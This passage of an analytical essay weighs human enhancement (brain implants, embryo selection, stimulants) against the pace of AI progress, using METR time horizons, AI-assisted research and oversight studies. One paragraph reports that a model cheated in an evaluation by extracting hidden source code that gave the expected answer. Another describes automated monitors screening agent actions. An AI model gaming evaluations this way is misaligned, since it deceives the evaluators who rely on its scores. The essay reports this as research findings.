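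Zhou mentions a possible mechanism. In a separate eye-tracking study, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when they had AI, and they might keep scanning less when the AI is off. She also gives good reasons for caution. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how many adenomas they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and called it an early signal.

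A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
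|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or harm in that group, and the experienced doctors' performance barely changed at any stage. The study's design is better than that of the Polish study because it followed each doctor through all three stages. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Most of the doctors used AI for only about a hundred procedures, and a few for two or three hundred, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of ten years of daily use.

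People can also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance (2026)* reports experiments in which some participants had an AI assistant for the early problems and then lost it. In a reading-comprehension test with 168 people, those who lost the assistant solved 76% of the last three problems, while those who never had one solved 89%. The people who lost it also skipped more problems. A single session with an AI can't have damaged anyone's reading ability, so the drop probably reflects less effort, or less practice on the earlier problems. That may be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would still be a problem in the first hours of a blackout.

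Students have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. In a 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who practised mathematics without AI, those who used a chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI.

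In Go, people seem to have become stronger by working with AI. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than five million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after programs overtook the best humans in 2016. Players also began choosing more moves that nobody had tried before. They can't consult a program during a tournament game, so they now play better than their predecessors even without AI help, though they still lose to the programs.

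The Go players study with AI but have to compete without it, and their income depends on how well they do. Office workers rarely have to perform without AI, and may come to avoid doing so. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, the results suggested that AI now saved time. METR couldn't say how much, partly because many programmers didn't submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI.

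### What does the implant add when it calls Grok?

In late October 2026 Neuralink published an account of its work with the man with ALS who gives Grok tasks by thought. Grok acts as an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, usually in many steps. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at his home and built prototypes of eight features. One detects from his brain activity when he is trying to speak, so he no longer needs to press a button before each sentence.

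The implant only turns his imagined sentence into words. Grok works out the steps and operates the computer. In the demonstration, Grok opened YouTube, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report points out that someone moving a cursor by thought might need dozens or hundreds of small commands to finish a task and have to watch the screen throughout. With an agent, one sentence is enough, and the implant needs no extra electrodes.

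A healthy person could speak the same sentence to the same agent and get the same result. The implant restores something the participant had lost, which is valuable, but anything beyond ordinary human ability comes from Grok. The better the agent is, the less the person has to tell it, so the feature looks more like evidence that a faster link between brain and machine is unnecessary. Tesla Mag says Neuralink presented it as a first example of what a faster link would make possible.

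If Grok were switched off, the patient could still talk through the implant. During the same visit he used it to call his wife, for the first time in seven years according to 凤凰网. If the implant failed, he would lose both Grok and this way of talking. Musk's companies supply both the implant and Grok, so the patient depends on them for both. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has tested the new features with only one participant. The company has published no figures on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliable the connection to Grok is.

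With an earlier participant, it was harder to separate the person's words from the AI's. Bradford Smith, who also has ALS, received his implant in November 2024. Grok suggested things for him to say in conversation and drafted some of his posts on X, according to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*. In one reply, he wrote that he was typing straight from his brain. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* pointed out that the reply contained several em-dashes, which chatbots use often. That's weak evidence that Grok wrote it, since many people use them too. If Grok did draft the reply and Smith read and agreed with it, the message was still his, just as a letter drafted by a secretary belongs to the person who signs it. But he might have said something different if Grok hadn't offered him a quick reply.

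### Could merging replace the person?

Susan Schneider, the philosopher who doubts that people would survive uploading, argued in a 2019 Financial Times article that merging with AI could amount to suicide for the human mind. Suppose someone who wants to keep pace with AI has parts of her brain replaced, one after another, with better artificial ones. If enough of her brain is replaced, she may no longer exist. In that case, a very capable being would remain, but she would not have kept pace with AI herself. Schneider adds that nobody knows how much replacement would be too much.

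The usual reply is that gradual change preserves a person. A woman of fifty has few of the beliefs or abilities she had at five, and her body has replaced most of its material, but she is still the same person because each stage grew out of the one before. Chalmers's case for gradual uploading relies on the same idea.

But his example is more favourable than a merge with AI would be, because each electronic part does exactly what the old piece of brain did. Someone who merges to keep pace needs parts that do something different. And a child's mind changes largely through her own experience, whereas an AI component would change whenever its maker released an update.

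Small steps can also add up to an outcome nobody would have chosen at the start. If a person hands over a tenth of her remaining decisions to an AI every year, she makes only 12% of them after twenty years (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), and no single year stands out as the one in which she gave up control. She would still be alive and have her own memories and attachments, just as a chief executive does after delegating most of a company's decisions. Schneider's objection applies to replacing parts of the brain, which nobody can do at present. People who use AI today risk losing skills and control over their decisions, but they don't risk ceasing to exist.

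Clark and Chalmers also argued that if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, interfering with it could in some cases be as serious as interfering with his body. By the same reasoning, if someone's mind extended into an AI system, a company that cut off her access or changed the model without asking would be injuring her, even if the contract described it as ending a service.

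## Could enhancement arrive before AI is out of reach?

Enhancement probably won't arrive in time if the aim is to match AI. The length of task that AI systems can complete has been doubling every three to seven months. At that pace, even a treatment that made people ten times as capable would keep them level with AI for only one or two years, and the methods that might produce such a large gain are probably decades away. The better argument for working on these methods is that AI progress might stall or governments might stop it.

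### How fast is AI improving?

Much of the debate about AI's speed relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR pays programmers and other specialists to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to each AI system and fits a curve of roughly this form:

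$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(L/H)^{b}}$$

Here *L* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

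METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. After an update in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

The slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

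Some well-informed forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The next one, released within weeks, reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

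The research institute Epoch AI measures progress differently, by combining many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's version and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). As a rule of thumb, a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The agreement with METR is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own data.

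### AI that helps to build AI

Progress could speed up further if AI systems do more of the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026 to find out how much this was already happening. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but it had little confidence in that finding.

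Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. Naam thinks much of the gain on public measures came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain.

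Making researchers more productive may not speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress only about doubled. METR considered the employees' estimates very weak evidence, though some gap is to be expected because researchers also have to wait for training runs and share a limited number of chips. A drug or implant that made each researcher 12 times as productive would run into the same delays.

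OpenAI has published more figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Staff who were interviewed said people still supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models.

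The METR report led several forecasters to expect superhuman AI sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him but notes that most people in AI safety still think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

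### What the benchmarks miss

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, because each has clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The people METR times are also new to the problem, so a "two-hour" task would often take someone who already knew the project much less time.

The longest horizons are also very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cheating makes horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

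These problems affect the trend less than they affect the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

AI lags further behind people in judgement. METR's November update included tasks that a computer can't easily score, such as designing a new test for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, so these abilities may improve more slowly than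 coding has.

Naam argues that the benchmarks also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. Using the companies' own data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length 33 times higher than OpenAI's. He adds that this task length for OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

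Both of OpenAI's trends could be right. The agents may be improving quickly at completing long tasks some of the time, but slowly at completing short ones reliably. Researchers may also give better agents harder jobs, which would hide some of the progress. Reliability matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to hand over to AI, since few grid companies would accept software that failed one time in five.

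### How many months would an enhancement buy?

Suppose that AI ability doubles every *T* months and has just drawn level with people. A treatment then multiplies human ability by *m*, once. AI catches up again after *t* months, when

$$2^{t/T} = m \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = T\log_2 m$$

Four and seven months are reasonable values to try for *T*.

| Human ability multiplied by | AI doubles every 4 months | AI doubles every 7 months |
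|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

Each further tenfold gain in human ability adds only another one or two years. If people are still ahead when the treatment arrives, it delays AI overtaking them by the same number of months. If AI is already ahead, the treatment can restore parity only if it arrives within that many months of AI passing people. With *T* at four months, a treatment that doubles human ability would have to arrive within four months.

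The formula assumes that human and AI ability lie on one scale. For speed, the time horizon gives that scale a fairly clear meaning, because METR measures tasks in human working time. If every programmer became twice as fast, a 16-hour task would take eight hours. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would then have an eight-hour one, and would need one doubling to get back to 16.

Speed and peak ability are different, though. Nobody knows how to convert a gain of 15 IQ points into a value of *m*, because the IQ scale has no true zero, so ratios between scores are meaningless.

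METR's time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold gain in human speed would give people less extra time before AI caught up in the first range than in the second.

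The formula also assumes that *T* stays constant. If AI research is speeding up, an enhancement will gain people fewer months than the table shows. If AI progress stops, the benefit could last indefinitely. But as long as the trend continues, no one-off gain is enough, and people would have to double their ability every four to seven months to stay level. Neuralink plans to double its channels almost that fast, every eight months, but more channels have so far done little to help people point faster than a mouse user, let alone think better.

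### When could each method be ready?

The dates in this table are rough, and most of them assume that the research succeeds.

| Method | What still has to happen | When it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Nothing | Now, but with small effects |
| Brain-computer interface with a million connections | Better electrodes, patient trials, approval, trials in healthy people | 2030s on Neuralink's plan, about 2060 or later on past trends |
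| Gene editing in adults | Many rounds of experiments | Decades |
| Embryo selection | The child grows up and trains | About 2047 to 2052, with small effects |
| Stronger germline methods | Up to two decades of research, then a childhood | 2060s or early 2070s |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning, modelling and enough computing power | A few decades |

Medical devices take a long time to reach healthy people. A paralysed man first moved a cursor using an array of electrodes in his brain in 2004. Twenty-two years later, Neuralink's trials had 26 participants, but Musk wants thousands of long-term users before he offers implants to healthy people.

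Adult methods avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts they would be ready sooner. Geneticists can learn which variants raise intelligence by studying people who already carry them. No such data exist for a new treatment of the adult brain, so researchers would have to try it, wait months or years to see whether the volunteers became better thinkers, and then revise it. Animal testing would help much less with measuring gains in intelligence than with checking safety. Ten rounds at two years each would take 20 years. Benson-Tilsen would reconsider if a government funded many of these experiments at once, on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

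Even if a germline method worked perfectly tomorrow, it could be too late. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's forum post *New cause area* objected that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years.

We can compare that with a milestone for AI, such as completing half of all projects that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. Reaching it from METR's figure of 40 hours, or one working week, requires a fiftyfold increase, which is 5.6 doublings. AI would reach the milestone in late 2028 if task length doubles every four months, or in early 2030 if it doubles every seven.

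Suppose METR's figure is far too high and AI can so far manage only two hours of real research, roughly what OpenAI's figures suggest. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so AI would reach the milestone in early 2030 or the second half of 2032. A child conceived now would be about five years old on the later date. For the child to become a researcher first, AI's doubling time would have to average more than two years from now on. That is possible, since exponential trends end, but there is no sign of such a slowdown yet in METR's figures or OpenAI's.

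### Shulman's estimate and the cyborg horse

Shulman reached much the same conclusion in 2023. He wrote that the available enhancements wouldn't let people keep up with advanced AI for more than "a few weeks or months," because research would keep improving AI while human brains stayed similar.

The formula suggests that this was about right. If the 10–20% laboratory gains that Bostrom and Roache described applied to every ability, they would add between two weeks and one month when *T* is four months, and between one and two months when *T* is seven. Such gains mostly don't carry over to every ability, so the true figure is probably lower. Shulman thought enhancement could still be useful if it helped people make better early decisions about AI, such as how to get its first advanced versions to do what people intend.

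On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses. They accept that someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. But they argue that the horse wouldn't have arrived before the car, even if engineers had started work on it two to twenty years before the first mass-market cars.

The analogy assumes that improving an evolved body is harder than building a machine from scratch. In 1993 Vinge thought that minds might be easier to improve than to build. The evidence since then favours Yudkowsky and Soares. Engineers have built machines that write software and prove theorems, while the best pills for healthy adults raise some test scores slightly for a few hours. This doesn't prove that brains can't be improved much, and far less money and effort has gone into trying than into building AI.

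### What if AI takes longer than expected?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that germline methods would be almost useless if AI surpassed people within 15 years. He argues that nobody should be very confident that it will, and in *New cause area* he gives a probability above 80% as an example of too much confidence.

His main reason is that current AI may have got most of its abilities by copying human writing. If so, its rapid progress doesn't show that it can produce important new ideas. People also still seem to need far fewer examples than AI does to learn something. He expects AI to speed up coding much more than the kind of research that matters most, because coding never held that research back.

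The evidence is mixed. METR's results on judgement tasks fit his view, as does OpenAI's finding that people still supply most of the key ideas. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

However, METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI that mainly assists researchers, which suggests AI can accelerate research considerably without having the best ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

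Benson-Tilsen's other argument is that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AI will probably arrive first. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived already. The chance of reaching year *n* without it is 0.9ⁿ. If strong enhancement would end the danger, and work done now would bring it forward from year 50 to year 40, the benefit is

$$0.9^{40} - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.0148 - 0.0052 \approx 0.01$$

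or about one percentage point less risk of catastrophe. That's a large benefit if the catastrophe is human extinction. He calls 10% an extremely aggressive assumption, since it gives an even chance of dangerous AI within seven years. The benefit depends heavily on this number:

| Chance of dangerous AI each year | Chance it hasn't arrived after 22 years | Benefit of having enhancement in year 40 instead of year 50 |
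|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 10% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 0.7% | 0.01 percentage points |

Many recent forecasts imply a chance of dangerous AI far above 10% for 2027 alone. The benefit would be almost nothing if that chance stayed the same every year, but a constant yearly chance poorly describes what most forecasters believe. Someone might be 90% sure that the trend will continue, with a 40% chance of dangerous AI each year, and see a 10% chance that the whole approach will stall, with only a 2% chance each year. For that forecaster, the benefit is about 0.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the case where AI stalls. So Benson-Tilsen's estimate can still hold for someone who expects quite short timelines, as long as they take seriously the possibility of being wrong.

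His other assumptions are harder to defend. Enhanced people might not be able to end the danger, and extra work now might bring the technology forward by two years instead of ten. With a one in five chance of ending the danger and two years saved, the benefit would fall from one percentage point to about 0.02. He admits in *New cause area* that some of the assumptions behind a fuller version of this calculation are "rather questionable."

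The calculation also doesn't support the argument for keeping pace, because it applies to a world in which AI has stalled or governments have stopped it for 40 years. Enhanced people in that world wouldn't be trying to match AI that kept improving.

### Could AI speed up the biology?

AI itself might speed up the development of enhancement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If biology sped up by the same factor, the two decades that the Berkeley Genomics Project allows for stronger germline methods would shrink to two years.

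It probably wouldn't apply evenly. The same paper expects smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and notes that people themselves are hard to speed up. We can split the time a method needs into research that AI can accelerate, *R*, and waiting that it can't, *W*. If AI makes the research *s* times as fast, then

$$\text{total time} = \frac{R}{s} + W$$

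For stronger germline methods, *R* is about 20 years and *W* is another 20 to 25. A tenfold speed-up in research cuts the total from 40–45 years to 22–27, and no research speed-up can bring it below 20. The research also includes some waiting, because scientists who test a method on monkeys have to let them grow up.

Adult methods have more to gain from faster research. If adult gene editing needed ten years of analysis and laboratory work and another ten of watching volunteers, a tenfold speed-up of the analysis and laboratory work would cut the total from 20 years to 11. Researchers could also test several versions at once, and better predictions of how a treatment affects the brain might remove some rounds of testing.

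AI could probably speed up brain emulation more than other kinds of enhancement, because much of the work is tracing neurons and fitting models, which doesn't involve waiting for children to grow up. Shulman expected that advanced AI could develop emulation quickly. But an AI capable of that would probably already be better than people at most research, so emulations would arrive after AI had pulled ahead and would have to catch up.

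A commenter under *New cause area* proposed building safe AI first and then using it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. That might be a good plan for improving people's lives, but it doesn't help them keep AI under control in the meantime, since they would already have to trust the AI to design changes to their own brains.

### What would an extra year or two allow?

People could also gain time by slowing AI down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up, which he hoped might provide an extra year or two. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. Amodei has since published a second essay on what legislation should include, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

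The formula for months gained can also be solved for *m*, the size of enhancement needed to provide as much time as a given delay. For a delay of *t* months, *m* = 2^(t/T).

| Delay in AI progress | Equivalent gain, *T* = 4 months | Equivalent gain, *T* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

No existing method of enhancement comes close to tripling human ability, so even a one-year delay would do more to keep people level with AI than anything now available. A slowdown would also make the benefit of any enhancement last longer. If AI companies agreed to halve their pace, *T* would rise from four months to eight, and a treatment that doubled human ability would give people eight extra months instead of four.

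But a year or two is not long enough to develop the enhancement. Neuralink might produce another version of its implant in that time. Researchers working on adult brains might complete one or two rounds of experiments. A baby conceived on the first day of the slowdown would be between 3 and 15 months old when it ended.

A pause long enough for today's embryos to become researchers would have to last 20 to 25 years, and waiting for the stronger germline methods could take 40 or more. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt superintelligence development for as long as necessary. That is a far larger request than Amodei's, and governments would have to keep rivals from cheating for a generation or two.

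Shulman suggested that American and Chinese leaders could use a brain-computer interface to verify that each was telling the truth about an AI treaty. No current implant can do that, and the leaders would have to agree to brain surgery or wait for a device that doesn't need it.

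## Would partial enhancement be enough to take work and decisions back?

Partial enhancement might help people take back some decisions, but not much of the work. Even if it left people well behind AI, it could help them check AI's work, particularly if a few very able people had years to do it and AI did not advance in that time. It would do much less to help people manage without AI, because the main shortages would be of workers, practice and equipment.

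### When is an answer easier to judge than to produce?

A formal proof is the clearest case of an answer that is easier to check than to find. Mathematicians write it in a language that a program called a proof assistant can read, and the program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it usually takes minutes or hours, and the person who runs the program doesn't need to be a good mathematician. Someone still has to make sure that the formally stated theorem is the one people wanted to prove.

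Ordinary proofs can be much harder to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on very long computer calculations. The referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't verify all of it. Hales then led a project to turn it into a formal proof, which took until 2014. Smarter referees might have got further with the original, but checking the formal version didn't require them.

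It's hard to see how anyone could do the same for a long-range plan. Suppose the grid company's software proposes where to build power lines over the next twenty years. An engineer can test whether the lines would carry the load the software predicts. But whether the plan is good depends on how many people buy electric cars and where factories open, which she won't know for twenty years. To judge the plan today, she needs her own forecast, and making that forecast is most of the work of planning.

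Decisions about research fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that used 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic's best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's own next step had been a strong one, models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the steps, so the percentages are rough. Human judgement still seems worth having, but a researcher doesn't know at the time whether she is making a strong move or taking a wrong turn.

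Proposals for AI alignment, which means making an AI reliably do what its builders intend, may be the hardest to judge, because nobody can safely test one on an AI that could overpower people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who reliably confused believing they knew how to turn lead into gold with actually knowing, though the two ought to feel different.

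A small calculation shows how good a judge would have to be. Suppose one in a hundred alignment proposals would work. Researchers accept 90% of the sound ones, but they also accept 20% of the unsound ones by mistake. The chance that an accepted proposal is sound is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 4\%$$

| Unsound proposals that researchers accept | Chance that an accepted proposal is sound |
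|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

An enhancement that halved the researchers' errors would be impressive, but the researchers would still be wrong about more than nine in ten of the proposals they accepted. These inputs are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. If an AI wrote its proposals to persuade, for instance, researchers would probably accept more of the bad ones.

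Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would reach something like the bottom row. They think such people might notice themselves rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer little evidence that intelligence has this effect, and very able scientists have defended bad theories for decades.

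Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, concedes that even very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs. But he argues that this is harder to do about a danger that seems concrete, and that understanding makes dangers concrete. People recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV because they know enough about infection to fear a virus they can't see.

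It would also be hard to tell whether enhanced judges were good enough. Researchers could plant flaws in proposals and count how many the judges caught. A good score would be encouraging, but the test would cover only the kinds of flaw that someone had thought of.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that when weaker AI systems oversaw stronger ones in several games, oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability widened. If the same holds for people overseeing AI, enhancement would improve their checking by narrowing the gap, but each new AI model would widen it again.

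### Too much to check

Even where people are good judges, AI agents may make too many decisions for them to review. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

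That is about one case for every 4.5 million decisions. If the reviewers were twice as fast, they could take 100 cases a week, but the monitors would still handle almost everything. More capable reviewers might be more useful designing the monitors than reading extra transcripts.

Anthropic has had the same problem with code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it, and human review became a bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes too. The company estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website.

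Anthropic's economic researchers found that the more understanding a worker brought to a coding agent, the more good work the agent did. Anthropic sells these agents, but the finding is plausible, and it suggests that partial enhancement could make people better supervisors. That would help while the AI was running, but it wouldn't necessarily enable people to do the work without the AI.

### Seventeen times as many

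If the hardest checking needs exceptional people, it matters how many of them enhancement could produce. As with embryo selection, a modest rise in the average would have a much larger effect at the top. If a whole population gains *d* SDs, the number of people above a cutoff that used to be *k* SDs over the average rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\Phi(k-d)}{1-\Phi(k)}$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. About 0.135% of people are more than 3 SDs above average, an IQ of 145. If everyone gained 1 SD, anyone who had been 2 SDs above average would now pass that mark, which is 2.28% of people. So people at that level would be about 17 times as common.

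| Old cutoff | IQ | How many times as common after everyone gains 1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs | 130 | 7 |
| 3 SDs | 145 | 17 |
| 4 SDs | 160 | 43 |
| 6 SDs | 190 | 290 |

If one bell curve fitted the whole world, the number of people above 6 SDs would rise from about eight to about 2,350.

No method now available adds 1 SD to anyone. Embryo selection adds perhaps half that at best, and few parents use it. The effect also depends heavily on how many people take part. If a random 1% of the population gained 1 SD, the number of people above the 3-SD mark would rise by only 16%. If the same 1% gained 3 SDs, there would be 4.7 times as many people above that mark as there are now, so a strong method for a few people can do more than a weak method for many. These figures also assume that people who are already very able gain as much as everyone else, but the knapsack trial suggested that stimulants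 help them least.

By the same rough arithmetic, about 11 million people alive today are already at 3 SDs, and hardly any of them work on making AI safe. Hiring another thousand of them would be cheaper and much quicker than raising the world's average. But Benson-Tilsen wants to reach 7 SDs, and there is probably nobody at that level to hire.

### Does more ability matter at the top?

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue in *Intellectual Precocity* that differences in intelligence still matter at very high levels, although many people believe they stop mattering above some threshold. Their main evidence is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s by giving the SAT, a university entrance exam, to gifted American children aged 13 or younger. The study used the SAT because tests for their age were too easy to show how much the children differed.

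The researchers divided more than 2,300 of these children, all in the top 1% for ability, into four groups by score. More than 25 years later, the top group was much more likely than the bottom group to have earned a doctorate, published research or obtained a patent. Even the bottom group did far better than the general population.

Lubinski and Benbow also describe two groups, totaling 579 people, who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. About three decades later, 37% of one group and 44% of the other had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the population, and 9% and 15% had patents, compared with 1%.

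Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores by age 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) reported this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, a study of 1,586 people in the top 1%. Higher degrees therefore don't fully explain why high scorers do well, though their scores might also have helped by getting them into better universities.

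The pattern also appears among competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who are some of the best young mathematicians in the world. Each extra point out of 42 was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications over a lifetime and 4.5% more citations, according to the University of Bath's *Invisible Geniuses*. If those percentages compound, a competitor who scored ten points more than another would publish about 29% more papers and receive about 55% more citations.

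This is good evidence that differences at the top matter, but it doesn't show what enhancement would do. Someone who was exceptional at 13 could use that ability throughout their education, whereas someone who gained ten IQ points at 40 could not have. Some of the outcomes are also competitive. Top universities have a limited number of jobs, so making every mathematician better wouldn't get them all jobs there. And patents and papers don't directly measure progress on hard problems.

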